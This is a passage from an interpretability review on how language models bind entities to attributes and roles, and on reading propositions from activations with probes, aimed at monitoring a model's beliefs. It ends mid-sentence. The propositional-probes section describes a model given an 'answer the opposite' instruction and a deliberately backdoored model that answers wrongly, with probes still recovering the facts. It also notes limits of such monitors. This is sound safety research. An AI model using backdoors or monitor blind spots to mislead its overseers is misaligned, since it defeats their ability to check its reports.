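In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. Where Bob lives is made up in the text, so the weights can't hold the answer, and something in the activations must connect Bob with Thailand.

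They proposed that the model adds a tag, or binding ID, to the activation of each entity and each attribute. With f for the vector of the item itself and b for the tag, the four activations are

Alice: f(Alice) + b_E(0)
France: f(France) + b_A(0)
Bob: f(Bob) + b_E(1)
Thailand: f(Thailand) + b_A(1)

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the attribute whose tag matches his. The tags for a person and a country with the same number can be different vectors, as long as later layers treat them as a pair.

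Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change activations or their apparent positions in LLaMA-30b. In one experiment, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France", Alice's country, with those of a country that had held the same position in another text. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and still answered "Bangkok" for Bob. In another, they altered the model's positional information so that the two people's activations appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that the model was not simply pairing each person with the nearest country.

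The most direct test swapped the tags without changing the items. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first country's activation from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. Averaging cancelled out the countries' identities and left mainly the difference between the two tags. They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, then did the same for people. The table shows the share of answers that still agreed with the original text.

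| Edit | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect. Evidence for arrangement requires this kind of intervention because swapping tags changes which items are paired without changing the items themselves.

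The tags also transferred between tasks to some extent. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the model's tags, which lowered accuracy to about chance (0.33), then inserted tags estimated from other texts. Accuracy rose to 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and only 0.47 with tags from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. Every sufficiently large model they tried in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the swaps worked better in the larger ones. But they also found a question-answering task on which the model bound items differently.

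A binding ID groups items into pairs. Given two statements about four cities, it shows which subject goes with which object, information that a list of role-specific features lacks. But in a single statement such as "Paris is north of Rome", both cities would share a binding ID, so something else would have to mark which one is in the north. The separate tags for entities and attributes could do this, but these experiments did not test it. Their entities came from one set and their attributes from another, so once the model had paired Alice with France, the roles were already clear because Alice is a person and France is a country.

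### Order and mixed retrieval

Feng and Steinhardt did not say what, if anything, their tags measured. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that much of the binding information was about order. They gave Llama2-7B lists that put seven objects in seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M, followed by the unfinished sentence "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's label in the unfinished sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At layer 8, the first component rose steadily with the box's place in the list.

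Moving the activation for Box Z one step along this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and two steps made it answer "map". In the three examples that Dai and colleagues print in full, 15 of 18 such moves produced the object at the intended place. In the other three moves, the model repeated or skipped an object. They attribute these errors to each place in the list occupying a range of values instead of a single point. They found similar structure in Llama3-8B, in a model tuned on code, and in models from the Qwen1.5 and Pythia families.

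Dai and colleagues separated order in the list from position in the text by putting filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list. Every box moved to a later token but kept its place among the boxes, and the value of the component hardly changed. This helps reconcile their result with Feng and Steinhardt's, because a model could assign tags by order of mention while it reads and then rely on the tags rather than the tokens' positions.

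A second control gives less support to the idea that this component binds objects to boxes. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The first object and the first box still had similar values, and the correlation across the list was only slightly lower than before. The component therefore mainly encodes the order in which objects and boxes appear, whether or not the text says that an object is in a box. A monitor that read matching values as "the apple is in Box E" would sometimes report relations that aren't in the text.

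Order is only part of how models find an answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, 2025) describes three kinds of retrieval that models combine. A model can find an item positionally, by its place in the sequence of pairs; lexically, by the identity of the item it is paired with; or reflexively, through a pointer to the item itself. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mixture varies with the context and that positional retrieval is strongest at the beginning and end of a text. Two of the three kinds of retrieval depend on what the items are, so an abstract tag that ignores content can't be the whole explanation. An experiment that changes only the tags may also miss bindings that the model could recover in another way.

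### Cells for entities and relations

A list of boxes needs only one index, because each box has one relation to one object. People in ordinary texts have several relations. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, published in April 2026, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui used texts of several sentences, such as one in which Sean hails from Phoenix and resides in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. They gave each attribute two numbers, one for its entity and one for its relation, numbering entities and relations in the order they first appear.

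| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix (1, 1) | Perm (1, 2) |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin (2, 1) | Berlin (2, 2) |

This setup is closer to the Paris and Rome case than the boxes are. Phoenix and Perm are both cities linked to Sean, so a model that only grouped items by person could not distinguish his birthplace from his home.

The researchers used regression to predict the two numbers from the activations at the cities' tokens. In a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions were enough to predict both almost perfectly. Along the first two directions, the activations formed a rough grid with one cell for each entity-relation pair. The pattern in Qwen3-8B was similar.

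They tested whether the model used the grid by asking questions that didn't name the relation, such as "Given that Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?" The model has to take the relation's number from the example and the entity's number from the name. They then moved the activation of a city such as Berlin across the grid, sampling 10,000 points. The city's score as an answer was highest within its original cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the activations within the grid's subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them within a random subspace had little or no effect. When they raised the relation's number at the example's token by one, the original answer's score fell and the score of the attribute in the next column rose.

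The grid seems to mix order of introduction with meaning. When two relations were alike in meaning, such as *works as* and *serves as*, their attributes lay closer together in the subspace than those of dissimilar relations, such as *works as* and *hates being*. *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear* found a similar effect in how GPT-J retrieves stored facts, such as the colour of a banana, as opposed to facts given in the text. A relation generalised better between entities with similar meanings. If roles and fillers were strictly separate, the relation would work equally well for all entities.

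The grid's location also depends on the subject matter. Directions fitted to one kind of text did not reliably recover the numbers in another until the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two. This improvement is less impressive because they calculated a separate shift for each cell, so choosing the right shift already requires knowing the cell.

### When the facts change

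In the experiments described so far, every fact in the text stays true to the end. Tang and colleagues used texts in which later sentences change earlier facts. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then gives operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, and also with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

They traced the retrieval for simple descriptions and for "put" through four groups of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention in a layer). In the early layers, heads at a box's label in the description collect the order information for the object in that box. In the middle layers, heads at the label in the question copy that information from the earlier mention, and a third group passes it on to the last token. Heads in later layers use the order information to find the object and raise its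 score. The model uses few of the same heads for both kinds of sentence in the first two steps, but it passes on order information in much the same subspace.

If a model kept an up-to-date record of all seven boxes, we would expect probes to find it. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether an object was in the box the question asked about. At the last token before the answer, the first set stayed below 0.3 accuracy on objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 0.12. The second set came close to 0.9, where chance was 0.5. The model represented which objects the text had mentioned, but not which box each was in. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts when it reaches the question, instead of updating a representation of the world as it processes the text.

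Linear probes would miss a record in a more complicated form, or one spread over many tokens. The result still matters for logging a system's beliefs as they change, because if the model works out what is in Box 3 only when someone asks, there may be no earlier state that represents the proposition.

"Remove" works differently from "put". To answer correctly, the model should mark that a particular object is no longer in a particular box. Probes suggested that it does, because they could decode from the box label's token whether the object was in that box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. But erasing this information from the label's token did not bring the removed object back into the answer, while erasing it from the object's token in the early layers did. The model therefore had information about the pair at the label's token but acted on a tag at the object's token,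 and that tag meant something closer to "the jar is gone" than to "the jar is gone from Box 2".

The original texts could not show the difference because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of text in which the difference matters, with 300 examples of each. In the first, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, which should leave Box 3 unchanged. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model wrongly left the object out.

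| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box that does not contain it | 84 | 49 |
| Removing one of two identical objects in different boxes | 56 | 27 |
| Removing an object and then putting it in another box | 62 | 1 |

Deleting the tag at the layer where this worked best corrected 59 to 74 per cent of the errors in the first two rows. It helped less in the third row, where the model also has to follow the order of the operations.

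For both the command "remove" and the negation "not", a model has to work out what the word applies to. Suppose a model treats "Rome is not north of Paris" the way CodeLlama treats "Remove the hat from Box 0", by attaching a mark to one concept instead of to the whole arrangement. It could answer many simple questions correctly but fail when a second statement uses the same concept.

### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

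McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, returned to tensor products in August 2026. Earlier work mostly tried to read structure out of activations, but they tried to rebuild activations from a structure, using a method called DISCOVER. It takes the words of an input as fillers and assigns each a role by a rule that the researchers choose. It then learns the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b comes as close as possible to the network's activation. Finally, the researchers replace the original activation with the rebuilt one and check whether the network still gives the right output.

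The first experiments used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Across four architectures and these three tasks, roles that counted a letter's position from both ends of the list gave an average accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations and 0.973 in the other. Giving every letter the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum, worked badly on all three tasks but well for networks that learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

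They next examined the vector at the full stop after a sentence in seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", they used the roles of subject, verb and object, and a separately trained decoder could reconstruct every sentence from the rebuilt vectors. These sentences do test role reversal, since any of the 80 occupations could be subject or object. With more varied sentences, including passives, roles based on word position fitted considerably better than roles based on grammar. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to record mostly word order. Word order distinguishes "Paris is north of Rome" from "Rome is north of Paris", but it would also distinguish an active sentence from a passive one that expresses the same proposition.

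The most extensive test used one model, GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three sentence-rewriting tasks. This time McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the varying parts of the input at every layer and let the model produce the answer. This worked best when the roles were designed for each task and each token's vector encoded that token and all the earlier ones. The model's accuracy then stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its usual level on all six tasks.

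This kind of success is easy to overrate because the researchers' own rules supply the roles, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x" for the programs. Applying these rules does some of the work of understanding the input before the model receives the rebuilt vectors. McCoy and colleagues also acknowledge that a good fit shows that the formula captures the information the network uses, but not that the network has everything the formula contains.

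Their interventions avoid part of this problem because they start from the model's own activations and change only one component. To move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they computed

new E = E − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

at every layer and token that the analysis said should change. GPT-OSS then answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

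| Change of role in GPT-OSS | Success |
|---|---|
| Exchange two numbers in a calculation | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

The average over all 31 kinds of edit, including changes of filler, was 0.903. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the tokens for the words concerned, changes of filler still worked nearly as well, but changes of role worked much less well. Information about a word's identity seems to stay near the word, while information about its role spreads over the text. Reading or steering at a single token may therefore capture which concepts are present but miss how they are arranged.

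They also asked whether a role works the same way for different fillers. A model could have one direction for Paris as subject and an unrelated one for Paris as object, and the formula could fit these by storing each pair separately. So they refitted the formula without some pairs, for instance leaving out every sentence with "scientist" as its subject, and tested it on those pairs. It predicted them better than chance for nearly all the networks, which would be impossible if each combination had its own arbitrary vector. In GPT-OSS, the exception was arithmetic.

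McCoy and colleagues take all this to support a position between the two options that Fodor and Pylyshyn left open, that networks come close to being symbol systems but never fully are. One of their reasons is a result with the longer sentences. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences from the model's real vectors but 96 per cent from the rebuilt ones, although it had been trained on the real ones. They infer that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of a structure that the formula realises exactly. But the formula also receives the correct words and positions as input, so the rebuilt vector restores any word that the model's vector has lost. Part of the gain may therefore come from information that the model no longer had at that point.

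The result also does not fully answer the original challenge, which was about what a system can do. Networks often fail on familiar words in unfamiliar roles. McCoy and colleagues cite a study in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may form well-structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. If so, the network would have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded but lack the abilities that the structure was supposed to explain.

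### Where the accounts disagree

Binding IDs use addition, whereas tensor products use multiplication. The difference matters less when each item has its own token. Adding tag 0 to Alice and tag 1 to Bob causes no confusion while the two vectors stay separate, and the small transformer that added an entity to a relation at each comma could keep its facts separate for the same reason. If we summed all the vectors into one, we could no longer tell which tag belonged to which item, and some form of multiplication would be necessary. A good fit to McCoy and colleagues' formula doesn't show which method a single token uses, because the formula can also express addition. If every filler and role vector includes an extra 1, the table of products also contains the original numbers of both vectors, and W can add them. The reconstructions from a single full stop are better evidence for multiplication.

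The disagreement about what a token's vector holds is harder to resolve. In McCoy and colleagues' best fit, each vector contains all the earlier words with their roles. Tang and colleagues found that the vector just before the answer shows which objects the text has mentioned, but not where they are. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a good fit does not prove that a model's vectors contain every pair in the formula. A model could also record words and their roles without working out the facts, for example retaining that "hat" was the object of "remove" without working out what is left in the box. Running Tang and colleagues' probes on GPT-OSS, or fitting tensor products to the box texts, would show how much the findings really conflict.

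All of these studies rely on texts generated from templates or a small grammar. Feng and Steinhardt's entities and attributes are never of the same kind, and in a list of boxes, the order of mention is a reliable guide to what is where. The cell-based study used a language model to make its texts more natural, but on a set of real documents it could identify the same signal only in passages that resembled those used to fit it. Tang and colleagues' new examples showed that a 13-billion-parameter model's correct answers about boxes depended partly on no object appearing twice, which the template had hidden.

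Templates also limit the tensor product results because, in most of McCoy and colleagues' tasks, grammatical role matches role in the proposition. The subject of an active sentence, for example, is also the one who acts. "Paris is north of Rome" and "Rome is south of Paris" would separate the two kinds of role, since they describe the same arrangement with the cities in opposite grammatical roles. An edit that puts Rome in the north should change a model's answers to the same questions whichever sentence it read. If the edit works for only one sentence, it has probably changed the grammar rather than the proposition.

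## Reading out propositions with probes and binding layers

Even if researchers know how a model ties Paris to its role, they still need a way to turn the model's activations into a readable statement such as "Paris is north of Rome". The simplest approach is to choose a proposition in advance and train a probe to predict whether it is true.

### Choosing the propositions in advance

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tried this on two early transformers, BART and T5, using text from two datasets. In Alchemy, someone gives instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. In TextWorld, a player explores a room in a text-based game, opening chests and picking up keys. Both datasets record what is true after each step, so the researchers could check propositions the text never states. For example, a chest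 is empty once the player has taken the only key out of it.

Their probe compares two vectors. They represent the proposition by running a sentence such as "The key is in the chest" through the same language model and averaging the vectors of its tokens. They represent the story by averaging the vectors at its words for the key and the chest. A classifier then labels the proposition true, false or unknown.

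The probe labelled every proposition correctly for about 75 per cent of beakers in Alchemy and for 95 to 97 per cent of objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld. Assuming that nothing had changed since the opening description would have given 63 per cent in Alchemy and 74 per cent in TextWorld. The probe got whole situations right in only 8 to 14 per cent of cases in Alchemy and 49 to 54 per cent in TextWorld. Most of what it read seems to come from the models' general pretraining, since a model trained only on the Alchemy texts did no better than assuming no change.

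These results are weak evidence about roles. For a relation between two things, the probe averages their vectors, and in a game like this a chest can contain a key but not the reverse. The probe could therefore do well by detecting that the two things are together.

BART and T5 also have an advantage over most current models. Their encoders process the whole text at once, so the vector at the first mention of a chest can reflect what happens to the chest later. A model that processes text from left to right can't update that vector with later text. Tang and colleagues trained 100 separate classifiers, one for each object, and found no complete record of their seven boxes at the last token, even in Llama-3.1-70B. Left-to-right processing may help explain this result.

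Board games provide cleaner examples. In a study that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the game Othello and then trained probes for propositions such as "There is a black tile on e4". When they edited the activations so that the probe's output changed from "black" to "white", the network's moves suited the altered board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported accuracies of up to 99 per cent in unsupervised grounding, which matches a model's features to the board without labelled examples.

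The edit matters because a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) found that earlier probing results on simple procedural texts did not match what language models predicted. It concluded that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

Othello is also unusually easy because the full list of propositions is short. Each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty, which makes 192 propositions. A thousand place names yield 999,000 statements of the form *X is north of Y*. Training a separate linear probe for each statement, on vectors of 5,120 numbers, would require about 5.1 billion weights in total, and each probe would need its own labelled examples.

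Li and colleagues' design doesn't need separate weights for each proposition, because one classifier can take any sentence as input. But someone still has to supply the sentence. A monitor that checks only whether the user is deceiving the model will not detect that the model is deceiving the user. Chalmers raises this objection to probing in general, arguing that thought logging has to pick up propositions nobody anticipated, which a probe trained on prespecified propositions can't do. He adds that training requires knowing the true state of the world, which is easy for a board game but much harder for ordinary conversation.

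### Building propositions from their parts

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) detect the parts of a proposition separately and then work out which belong together. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions, and texts about two people, each with a country, a favourite food and an occupation. For "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru", the method should output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru).

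#### Finding the concepts

The texts draw on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. Feng and colleagues train one probe for each of these four domains. To get a direction uᵢ for Italy, they average the activations that represent Italy and subtract the average over all the countries. At each token, with activation Z, the country probe then returns

the country i with the largest uᵢ·Z, if that product exceeds a threshold h; otherwise nothing

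Because of the threshold, the probe outputs nothing at words such as "lives". The four probes have 131 directions in total, enough to form 4,260 different propositions.

#### Finding the binding subspace

To decide which person goes with which country, the method relies on binding IDs, the tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found in their earlier work. That work had estimated the difference between two people's tags, and between two countries' tags, but not how a person's tag relates to a country's. Feng and colleagues assume that there is a matrix H for which

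b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(m)

is large when the person's tag b_E(k) and the country's tag b_A(m) belong together (k = m), and small otherwise.

To find H, they first erase the binding in a text about two people. They move both people's activations to the midpoint between the two tags and do the same for the countries. The model then has to guess who lives where, so the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.5. Next they push the two people apart, adding a vector x to one and subtracting it from the other, and push the countries apart by a vector y in the same way. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the correct answer after both pushes. If F is roughly bilinear, then

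F(x, y) ≈ ½ + xᵀHy

up to a scaling factor. Pushing only the people changes nothing, because a tag on Greg is useless unless some country has a matching one. Pushing both helps if x and y match. H is therefore the table of mixed second derivatives of F, which measures how much a change in x alters the effect of a change in y. Such a table is part of what mathematicians call a Hessian.

Feng and colleagues then decompose H into USVᵀ and keep its 50 strongest directions out of 5,120. The similarity of two tokens s and t is

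d(s, t) = Zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zₜ

using activations from a middle layer. They could have fitted a subspace to labelled examples instead, but it might have captured only the tags in those examples. When they tried a standard method of that kind, the subspace it found could swap the first two people's bindings but not those of the second and third. The Hessian's subspace could do both, although they had computed it from texts with only two people.

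#### Matching

In the last step, the algorithm matches each country, food or occupation that the probes detect to the name with the highest similarity. If Italy scores 8 with Greg and −7 with Laura, it outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The domain determines the relation, because in these texts a country is always where someone lives, a food is something they like to eat, and an occupation is their job.

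### When the model's answers and the probes diverge

Feng and colleagues fitted the probes to texts made from a simple English template. For harder tests, they had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the facts as a short story and then translate the story into Spanish. These harder texts may not have been entirely new to the method because, according to one appendix, the researchers chose the detection thresholds using stories and translations set aside for validation.

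They compared the probes with asking the model questions such as "What is the occupation of John?" and restricting its answers to the listed options. They also tried to make the model answer wrongly. In one test they put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another they trained a backdoor into the model so that it gave wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts.

The table shows how often each method recovered all six facts in a text, and the average overlap between its propositions and the true ones. The overlap is the number of propositions in both sets divided by the number in either. A method that got five facts right and one wrong would score 5/7, or 0.71. One that found every attribute but assigned them all to the same person would score 3/9, or 0.33.

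| Text | All six right: asking | All six right: probes | Overlap: asking | Overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, "opposite" instruction | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Story, "opposite" instruction | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story, "opposite" instruction | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
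| Spanish story, backdoored model | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In ordinary conditions, one should simply ask the model; the probes are useful when its answers are unreliable. Instructing the model to answer the opposite hardly affected the probes. The backdoor lowered their scores, but they still recovered most of the facts from a model that answered every question wrongly. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap fell to about 0.3 on all three kinds of text, as expected if the probes identified the concepts but not whom they belonged to.

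A third test used gender stereotypes. A text might say that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO lives in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. Feng and colleagues asked the model for the CEO's gender, and used the probes to check whether "CEO" had higher binding similarity with "male" or "female". Both methods were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the drop was much smaller for the probes. They infer that bias enters both when the model binds the items and when it answers.

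They conclude that models often represent their input faithfully but report it unfaithfully. The results support this if "represent" means recording what the text says, but they don't show that the model accepts it, because every score measures agreement with the text. If someone introduced the statements about Greg as lies, a probe that worked the same way would presumably still output LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

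*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* later applied its own method to the gender test, reading the bound entity's number directly from the activation at a word such as "female". Its accuracy was 0.95 on texts that fitted the stereotype and 0.94 on those that did not, both higher than the figures Feng and colleagues published. This is an encouraging extension but not a replication, and the improvement may be partly due to the model, since the original figures came from an older one.

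### Parts of the proposition that the probes don't read

The propositional probes worked partly because the texts were so restricted. The similarity measure is symmetric, with d(s, t) = d(t, s). This causes no trouble with Greg and Italy, since Greg can't be a country. But for "Paris is north of Rome", the measure could at best show that Paris and Rome belong together. It would give the same number for "Rome is north of Paris", and the domain probes could not be used to tell which city is north of the other, because both are places.

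The method also infers the relation instead of reading it. The algorithm would probably output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) for "Greg left Italy", "Greg hates Italy" and "Greg does not live in Italy", because each mentions a person and a country. It has no step that looks for "not", and it always assigns a detected country to the best available name, however poor the match.

In a text about three people, the binding measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swapping their activations within the subspace swapped the model's answers. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the 50 directions have nothing to do with binding. Such directions would add noise to the similarity score without interfering with a swap.

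Additional tests suggest that the measure detects more than which words are close together. It still worked when a long phrase such as "a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants" separated a name from its country, and when one sentence said that Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively. It also matched "the former" and "the latter" to the right people. The order of the names and attributes had some effect, and the probes failed on one nested arrangement. The model's answers also became less reliable when the order was unusual, so part of the problem may be in the model rather than the probes.

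### From concepts to a proposition in four stages

Chalmers finds the propositional probes suggestive but still far from open-ended. He proposes combining them with SAEs. The SAEs would supply concepts that nobody listed in advance, and binding probes would determine which of them belong together. He calls this one possible avenue and says there is a long way to go.

We can write his suggestion as a pipeline. For "Paris is north of Rome", it would have the following stages.

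| Stage | Desired output | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find concepts | Paris, Rome, *north of*, and "not" if it occurs | Features with reliable labels, for relations and negation as well as for things |
| Assign roles | Paris in the first place, Rome in the second | A measurement that changes when the two cities exchange roles |
| Identify the relation | *North of*, as opposed to *south of* or *near* | A link between the relation and this particular pair of cities |
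| Emit a proposition | NorthOf(Paris, Rome) | A rule for when the parts are complete, and for what any "not" applies to |

Feng and colleagues' method reads the concepts from the activations, as well as which person each attribute belongs to. It takes the roles and the relation from the domains.

Existing SAEs would make the first stage difficult. Chalmers reports that in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, about 100 features are active at a time, and slightly under half of all the features seem interpretable when Claude interprets them. Only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own feature. The pipeline might therefore miss a claim about one of the other boroughs, even if its later stages worked well.

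Some features are not concepts that the model is representing. Chalmers's example is a feature active when the model is sycophantic. Someone can flatter people without thinking about flattery, so the feature may mark a tendency in the model's behaviour. If the pipeline treated it as a concept, it might output that the user is sycophantic when in fact the model is.

The binding stage would also need to change. Feng and colleagues measure similarity between whole tokens, which works when each token contributes one concept. If two tokens each have 100 active features, a high similarity between the tokens doesn't identify which of the 10,000 possible pairs of features are bound together.

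The relation numbers from the cell-based method could help to identify the relation, but they follow the order in which relations appear in the text. Knowing that Rome belongs to relation 2 is therefore useful only if another step identifies relation 2 as *north of*. However, the order need not be the same for every person. When the researchers changed the order in which later sentences mentioned the attributes, a map fitted to the altered texts still predicted the original numbers well (R² around 0.8).

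Errors multiply along a pipeline. Suppose each of the four stages is correct 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. All four are then correct with probability

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

and the chance of getting six such propositions right is about 0.29. Real errors are not independent. If the name probe misses Greg, for instance, all three facts about him are lost together.

Feng and colleagues' results show the effect in practice. On the English stories, the name probe found exactly the right set of names in 99 per cent of texts, and the food, country and occupation probes did the same for their concepts in 85, 92 and 88 per cent. If these errors were independent, all four probes would be right in 68 per cent of texts, but the full method recovered all six facts in only 55 per cent. On that assumption, the binding step failed in roughly a fifth of the texts for which the concepts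 were correct. For the Spanish stories, the same calculation gives 35 per cent for the four probes together, and the full method achieved 26 per cent. The food probe was the weakest part there, at 58 per cent, so improving the binding measure alone would not help much.

### Adding structure to the autoencoder

Instead of attaching a binding probe to an SAE, one could change the SAE itself. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that a network stores two kinds of information in the same activations: which features are present, and how they combine. "Surprise" together with "birthday" suggests joy, for example, while "surprise" together with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. To capture such effects, he adds two components to an ordinary SAE. One is linear. The other multiplies features together in pairs:

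½[(Σ fᵢvᵢ)² − Σ (fᵢvᵢ)²] = sum of (fᵢvᵢ)(fⱼvⱼ) over all pairs i < j

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is a learned vector of 300 numbers, and the multiplication is entry by entry.

Claflin tested this on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using an SAE with 50,000 features. Training all the components together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162. He also measured how far the model's predictions shifted when it ran on reconstructed activations. The linear component alone reduced this shift by 50.9 per cent, the products alone by 8.6 per cent, and both together by 51.9 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on multiplying features. He suggests that a much larger SAE could learn some of the linear part.

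The products don't show which concept has which role in a sentence. Suppose *Paris* and *Rome* both have strength 1 in two sentences, and their vectors are the single numbers 2 and 3. The formula gives ½(5² − 13) = 6 whether the sentence puts Paris or Rome in the north. The same limit applies to any autoencoder that computes interaction terms from its list of features, however complicated those terms are, because two sentences with the same features at the same strengths will get the same terms. To distinguish the sentences, the encoder would have to give them different features or strengths.

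Claflin's behavioural experiment varied whether a text was formal or casual and whether it was emotional or neutral. Changing one interaction feature affected the model's preference for words such as "profoundly" and "totally" in a way that depended on both properties together (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence for one feature, chosen from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the experimental conditions. The experiment did not use role-swapped sentences, so it concerns how two properties of a text combine, not which of two things has which role.

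Products of a filler and a role, as in Smolensky's scheme, would be more useful here than products of two fillers, but the autoencoder would have to learn the roles itself.

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as "concept binding", but uses the term differently. The method reserves a slot in the SAE for each of six concepts and trains the SAE to use that slot. The concepts are relations from short biographies: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The SAE also has 100,000 free features. One term in the training objective rewards the SAE when the matching slot is the most active of the six, such as the university slot for a question about where someone studied.

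Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, which they had trained on biographies of 1,000 invented people. At the sixth of its twelve layers, each relation activated its own slot without error, even for questions phrased in new ways. They could also change which fact the model retrieved. If a question asked for someone's university and they added the direction for employer, the model named that person's employer in up to 85 per cent of cases.

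This binds a concept to a place in the dictionary, but it does not bind Paris to the role of the more northerly city. The edit changes the relation but not the person, and each question mentions only one person, so no two people can swap roles. The method could still help identify the relation, if that relation has a slot.

### A test for proposition readers

A convincing test would use sentences that contain the same concepts but express different propositions. Paris and Rome are less suitable subjects because a model may rely on their locations as learned in training instead of on the sentence. Unfamiliar people are better subjects because the text is the only source of information about them.

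| Sentence | Required output |
|---|---|
| Alice is taller than Bob. | Taller(Alice, Bob) |
| Bob is taller than Alice. | Taller(Bob, Alice) |
| Alice is not taller than Bob. | Not Taller(Alice, Bob) |
| Bob is not taller than Alice. | Not Taller(Bob, Alice) |

A method should get credit only if it gets all four items in a set right. A method that ignored both the order and "not" would give the same output for all four and get one right. If it detected the order but missed "not", it would get two right. Neither would ever complete a set, and a method that picked at random among the four outputs would complete one set in 256 on average.

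The test should also include sentences such as "Bob is shorter than Alice" and accept either Shorter(Bob, Alice) or Taller(Alice, Bob) as the output. This would catch a method that always treats the person named first as taller.

Some relations should be left out of the data used to fit the roles and the binding. Researchers could fit the method on *taller than* and *older than*, then test it on *richer than*. They might need a new feature to recognise *richer than*, but they should not refit the part that assigns the roles. Feng and colleagues have had some success with this kind of transfer. They derived their binding subspace only from texts about names and countries, and it also linked people to their foods and occupations.

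| Method | Role-swapped pairs | Negated pairs | New relations | Intervention on binding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | No | No | Partly: binding fitted on countries worked for foods and jobs | Yes, for people and countries |
| Claflin | No | No | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | No, only new phrasings | No, the edit changes the relation |

Finally, an intervention should exchange the roles while leaving the concepts alone. If P is the matrix that projects an activation onto the proposed subspace for roles, the edit is

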